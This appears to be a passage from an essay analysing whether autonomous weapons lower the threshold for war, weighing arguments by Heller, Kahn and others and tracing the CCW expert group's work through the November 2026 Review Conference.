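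Heller's other objection is harder to answer. High-altitude bombing, drones, rocket artillery and sniper rifles also keep soldiers out of danger, so the argument counts against most modern weapons. He extends the objection to weapons that spare foreign civilians. In experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries, support for military action fell as the civilian death toll rose. More precise weapons could therefore also make war easier to start, and a consistent critic would have to regret their precision.

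States can ban one dangerous weapon without banning every similar one. But Heller shows that many weapons make it easier to resort to war, so this effect alone does not single out autonomous weapons. Critics of autonomous weapons need evidence that the effect is unusually large for these weapons, or another objection that does not apply to a sniper rifle.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether the Protocol or "any other rule of international law applicable" to that state would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Phillips describes this review as a check on compatibility with IHL, but the article's wording is broad enough to include the UN Charter.

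Article 36 does not oblige a state to ban a weapon because it makes war more tempting, though a state could choose to study that effect as a matter of policy. The Charter forbids aggression with any weapon, so if a reviewer asked whether some use of a weapon could violate the Charter, the answer would be yes even for a rifle. Article 36 also concerns a weapon's use, whereas the threshold effect influences a decision that leaders make before anyone has used the weapon. And each government reviews its own weapons, and few would report that buying one would make them too willing to go to war.

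### More wars with fewer deaths

If a general ban is compatible with the equality of belligerents, the case for it depends on its consequences. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Heller quotes, expects autonomous weapons to make wars less bad and therefore more likely. Whether that saves lives overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose that without autonomous weapons the world would have 10 wars in some period, with 1,000 deaths each, or 10,000 in all. With them, it has 15 wars with 700 deaths each, or 10,500 in all, so 500 more people die even though each war is less deadly. At 700 deaths per war, it would take about 14.3 wars to reach 10,000 deaths, so the weapons save lives only if they increase the number of wars by less than about 43%. More generally, if they reduce the deaths per war by a share s, the break-even increase in the number of wars is s/(1 − s). This is about 11%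 if deaths per war fall by 10%, and 100% if they fall by half.

The drone experiments found little or no effect on public support, so they give little reason to expect an increase as large as 43%. On those figures, the weapons might well save lives overall.

But the total doesn't show who dies. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 deaths in each war are the attacker's soldiers, and the weapons prevent 300 of those deaths and no others.

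| Deaths | 10 wars without the weapons | 15 wars with them |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' soldiers | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,500 |

Any increase in the number of wars means more deaths among everyone except the attackers' soldiers. This would change if autonomous weapons also spared civilians, as Heller expects them to do eventually. But if the number of wars rose from 10 to 15, deaths among everyone else would have to fall from 600 to 400 per war to keep their total from rising.

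The figures also don't show what the wars are for. Five additional wars could be worth the harm they caused if they stopped massacres, but not if they were fought for conquest, even if almost nobody died in them.

### Riskless fighting and the licence to kill

The American legal philosopher Paul Kahn argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that when the two sides no longer impose risks on each other, warfare must become policing. It then needs different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) includes his figurative statement of the underlying idea, that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". If Kahn is right, the lack of risk that makes autonomous weapons tempting to leaders also removes the permission to fight with them.

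Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, applies a similar argument to the United States, which fought the Kosovo war of 1999 without losing anyone in combat. He argues that soldiers may kill each other because each acts in self-defence against the other. He concedes that hardly any war has been truly symmetrical and that every army tries to strike without exposing itself, so he requires only rough symmetry at the strategic level. That makes it hard to say at what point an army loses its moral permission to kill.

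IHL contains no such condition. An artillery crew may shell a barracks full of sleeping soldiers who cannot hit back. The moral premise is doubtful too. McMahan uses the example of a bank robber to argue that being in danger does not by itself give anyone a right to kill, and *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* makes the same argument with a similar villain. Being safe does not remove a right to kill either, since a defender who can stop an invasion from a bunker does not wrong the invaders by staying inside. Heller appeals to the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, under which commanders should not expose their soldiers to danger without good reason.

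Kahn's condition would also make the rules of conduct depend on which army had the better equipment. If one army sent machines and the other sent soldiers, only the soldiers would be risking their lives, so only they would have the licence to kill, even if their side had started the war.

He is more persuasive about policing. Police officers who are in no danger are expected to arrest a suspect rather than shoot him. A state whose machines control an area, with none of its own soldiers there to protect, has less excuse for killing a fighter it could capture. IHL already protects fighters who surrender. States could go further and require autonomous weapons to give fighters the chance to surrender whenever feasible, and that rule could bind both aggressor and defender.

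## Whether the concern belongs in the CCW talks

A weapons ban that applies to both sides is consistent with the equality of belligerents, even if its purpose is to make war less likely. Whether states can adopt a ban for that purpose in the current talks depends on the scope of the CCW and the mandate its parties have given their negotiators.

### What ties the talks to jus in bello

The CCW has 128 parties and works through protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

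Article 1 applies the CCW and its protocols to the situations covered by Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions, which are armed conflicts between states, and occupations. It also includes wars in which peoples fight colonial domination, foreign occupation or racist regimes, which Additional Protocol I treats as international conflicts. In 2001 the member states agreed to extend the CCW to civil wars. The treaty therefore regulates how the warring sides fight, and Article 1 does not cover a government's decision to start a war.

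In 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention" (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). They later gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus. Its 2023 mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), kept nearly the same phrase. The Group was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

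In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven Guiding Principles. The last calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for dealing with autonomous weapons and describes the Convention as seeking a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. This balance belongs to jus in bello, because military necessity concerns what an army needs to win, whether or not it should be fighting.

But Article 1 determines when the rules apply, not why states adopt them. A protocol that banned the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict would therefore be consistent with it, whatever the motives of the protocol's supporters. A cap on how many of these weapons a state could own in peacetime, like the limits in the Cold War stability treaties, would be much harder to reconcile with Article 1.

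### The textual case for a wider remit

The CCW's preamble opens by recalling the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. The parties later express a desire to contribute to "the ending of the arms race" and to confidence among states, and so to all peoples' aspiration to live in peace. They also hope that limits on use will help disarmament talks to end the production, stockpiling and proliferation of the weapons concerned. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of the context for interpreting a treaty, so a delegate could argue that a mandate tied to the CCW's objectives and purpose covers the prevention of war.

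The Guiding Principles also support this reading. Their opening sentence names the UN Charter alongside IHL. Chengeta and Manyatera, in the *Midlands State University Law Review*, mistakenly say that the principles make jus in bello, and not jus ad bellum, the guide for the Group's work, although the correct wording would have helped their argument for a wider remit. Another principle asks states that develop or acquire such weapons to consider the risk of proliferation and of terrorist groups obtaining them. These are security concerns that arise before any battle. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also goes beyond the battlefield, as it forbids states to transfer the lasers as well as to use them.

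The parties can discuss security within the CCW and accept some duties that apply in peacetime, but that does not mean they have agreed to write rules on the resort to force. The preamble only recalls a duty that states already have under the UN Charter, and keeping weapons from terrorists is a different problem from restraining governments that own them. The preamble does support the more modest claim that a state may give the prevention of war as a reason for restricting a weapon.

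### How the talks moved to the CCW

The debate at the UN began in the Human Rights Council. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, presented a report calling for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. He also made the threshold argument in the report, warning that the decision to use force might become a largely financial or diplomatic question.

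Heyns also anticipated the defence that using robots is better than sending troops. He argued that if the public would not support a ground invasion, the real alternative to using robots might be to use no force at all. He accepted that drones and high-altitude bombing raise the same problem, but thought that removing the risk to one's own side altogether was different in kind from reducing it.

The Human Rights Council was a natural place for this argument, because the right to life matters both to the decision to use force and to how a state uses it. But some states soon argued that the subject belonged in the CCW, whose parties took it up that November.

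States have raised the threshold argument in the CCW talks. Austria did so in 2014, and China did so in a 2016 position paper. In 2018 the African Group told the CCW that autonomous weapons were irreconcilable with "silencing the guns", the African Union's programme for ending wars on the continent. Ending wars is an aim of jus ad bellum, since better conduct in war would not achieve it.

Other states wanted narrower talks. In 2021 Russia said that the GGE's discussions "should not go beyond" the CCW's scope. France wanted any framework to aim primarily at ensuring that IHL continued to apply fully to all weapons, and the United Kingdom considered IHL and existing regulation sufficient. Chengeta and Manyatera describe the American position as similar.

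In December 2021 Israel and India objected even to a mention of international human rights law in the GGE's report. The Indian delegate said that the Group could keep discussing it "till the cows go home" without India's agreement. Australia replied that human rights law does apply in some circumstances. Israel argued that the report should not mention law outside the CCW's mandate. That argument would also exclude jus ad bellum, although nobody in the exchange was discussing the decision to go to war.

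Some supporters of the CCW as a forum wanted strong rules. The Philippines and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had warned of accidental wars between autonomous weapons, both wanted a binding protocol there. Canada valued the CCW because its parties include the major military powers. That is a good reason to negotiate there, although each of those powers also has a veto.

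### The states most likely to be attacked

For a government that fears invasion, the ban on aggression comes before any rule on how the invader fights. Chengeta and Manyatera quote a description of jus ad bellum as "an outer layer of protection of the right to life" from a chapter on armed drones that Chengeta wrote with Heyns and others. They object that diplomats who insist on IHL alone exclude the main worry of the countries most likely to be attacked.

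Chengeta and Manyatera connect this to colonial history. Twelve states negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and twenty years later imperial powers met in Berlin to divide up Africa. They argue that African governments must now fit their concerns into legal categories drawn up without them. They call this epistemic injustice, meaning that people are denied a proper hearing as sources of knowledge. They want states to give jus ad bellum, jus in bello and human rights law equal standing, and to recognise a real risk to peace as a ground for declaring a weapon unlawful in itself. They would move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly.

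The history is less one-sided than they suggest. They write that all African countries were under colonial rule when states negotiated the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but Egypt and Ethiopia were independent and took part. More importantly, newly independent states helped to write Additional Protocol I in the 1970s and won the clause on anti-colonial wars that Article 1 of the CCW now incorporates. Under that clause, what a people is fighting for affects how the conflict is classified, but the same rules then apply to both sides. African and Asian governments therefore changed jus in bello without giving up the equal treatment of both sides.

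Their example from the International Criminal Court is also weak. They complain that powerful states kept aggression out of the category of crimes against humanity. But the Court's founding treaty listed aggression as a separate crime, and the Court has had jurisdiction over it, within tight limits, since 2018. Their article appeared in May 2026, but its account of state positions ends in 2021.

Their central complaint still stands despite these errors, because the fear of invasion is just as serious even though it belongs to another branch of law. Their best argument for a different forum is that the CCW does not cover some uses of autonomous weapons, even on a generous reading of its preamble. Police forces could use these weapons, and states could use them against suspected terrorists in countries where there is no armed conflict.

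The main argument against a wider remit is that it would endanger consensus. If the GGE discussed which weapons encourage aggression, it would soon be debating which governments are aggressors. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the CCW, and each could block a decision. They can agree that a weapon must be capable of distinguishing soldiers from civilians without agreeing on who is the aggressor, because IHL is neutral on that question. A debate about the causes of war could undermine that neutrality.

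The need for consensus is a reason to keep blame for particular wars off the agenda. It is a weaker argument against a ban that binds everyone, because the Group could agree on one without identifying an aggressor. The narrow remit has also not produced a treaty, which makes the appeal to consensus less persuasive.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a useful precedent for Chengeta and Manyatera's proposal. Before approving an export of conventional arms, a government must assess whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them for serious violations of IHL or human rights law. States can therefore combine both concerns in one treaty and still apply the same rules to every state that joins. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text, so its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. But Russia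 has not signed the treaty and the United States has not ratified it, so two of the largest arms exporters are not bound by it.

### General Assembly resolutions and the rolling text

The General Assembly has already included the threshold argument in a resolution on autonomous weapons, Resolution 78/241, which it adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race, proliferation and "lowering the threshold for conflict". A year later, in Resolution 79/62, it arranged consultations in New York, open to all UN members, that covered security and ethics as well as law.

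The phrase about lowering the threshold for conflict is in the preamble of Resolution 78/241, which does not bind states. The resolution shows that a large majority of states accept the concern as a legitimate part of the subject, but it does not commit them to a rule based on that concern.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE in Geneva, maintained its draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). The version of 18 December 2025 would prohibit LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be operated in compliance with IHL. It also calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, and lists ways to provide them, such as limits on targets, duration and area. It contains no clause on the resort to force.

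The draft borrows two passages from the CCW's preamble, both about the conduct of war. The first states that the parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of weapons, and the second states that custom, humanity and public conscience protect people where no treaty does. The draft omits the preamble's paragraphs on the UN Charter and the arms race.

Some of its provisions could still help prevent wars. It would prohibit the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and it asks states to ensure they can deactivate their weapons in time. These rules might stop an accidental exchange of fire from spreading, but they would not restrain a government that chose to start a war.

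Under one clause, which went beyond use, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. The clause would have applied in peacetime, but the test was still compliance with IHL. A state could therefore have built any number of compliant weapons, even if having them made it more willing to attack a neighbour.

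The GGE discussed this draft from 2 to 6 March 2026, just after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. The war gave delegates an obvious occasion to discuss the decision to attack. But Varella (2026), writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, mentions no delegate who asked whether the technology had made the attack more likely. Varella discusses the war in connection with the use of AI for targeting and the harm to people in Iran. Varella also connects it to the American delegation's refusal to accept the words "human control"; the delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Even the League, which was founded to oppose war, treated this war mainly as a reason for tighter control over targeting.

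### The report of 4 September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The day before, the chair had removed the paragraph on manufacturing and related issues, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address the risks of transferring autonomous weapons. The deletion reduced the report's peacetime provisions, even though their standard was IHL rather than the risk of war.

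The chair brought another paragraph into line with the CCW's preamble, but there is no sign that he took up the preamble's language on the Charter or the arms race. A few days later, he summarised the adopted report at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed five topics, none of which deals with the resort to war: a description of LAWS, the application of IHL and related prohibitions, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility.

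The chair described the purpose of human control as compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". The December draft had referred to "international law, in particular IHL", which could include the UN Charter. If his description was accurate, the wording had moved slightly closer to jus in bello.

At the same meeting, Austria continued to link autonomous weapons to jus ad bellum, citing their "fundamental impact on peace and security" as a reason to conclude negotiations quickly. The United Kingdom praised the CCW for grounding the discussion in IHL, and Russia warned that taking the issue to another forum would be counterproductive.

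The report was modest even as a statement of IHL. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the report was adopted that its references to control and human judgement created no standards beyond existing IHL. The ICRC later complained that the GGE had only confirmed general principles of IHL, and that a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been dropped from the final text. That ban might have done more than any other proposal to prevent unintended wars.

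### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against. China abstained, ten years after warning that these weapons would make wars more frequent. Most governments were thus using the Assembly to pressure the CCW, not to replace it as Chengeta and Manyatera recommend.

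The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

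Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports by Politico and NPR that supporters of binding rules softened their position in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

The deal contains no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The GGE will continue to meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Its task is to draft, by consensus, an instrument that specifies the principles and requirements of IHL for LAWS and how states should implement them. The GGE will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

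The threshold argument fits this task less well than it fit the 2023 mandate. The earlier reference to the Convention's objectives and purpose let a delegate appeal to the preamble's concern with peace, whereas the new instrument's stated subject is IHL. But 日本時事新聞 also reports that the Group may consider whether IHL needs further development. When the Group meets again on 1 March 2027, a state could still propose banning the use of some autonomous weapons by aggressor and defender alike, and argue partly that the ban would make war less tempting. Russia or the United States could block the proposal.
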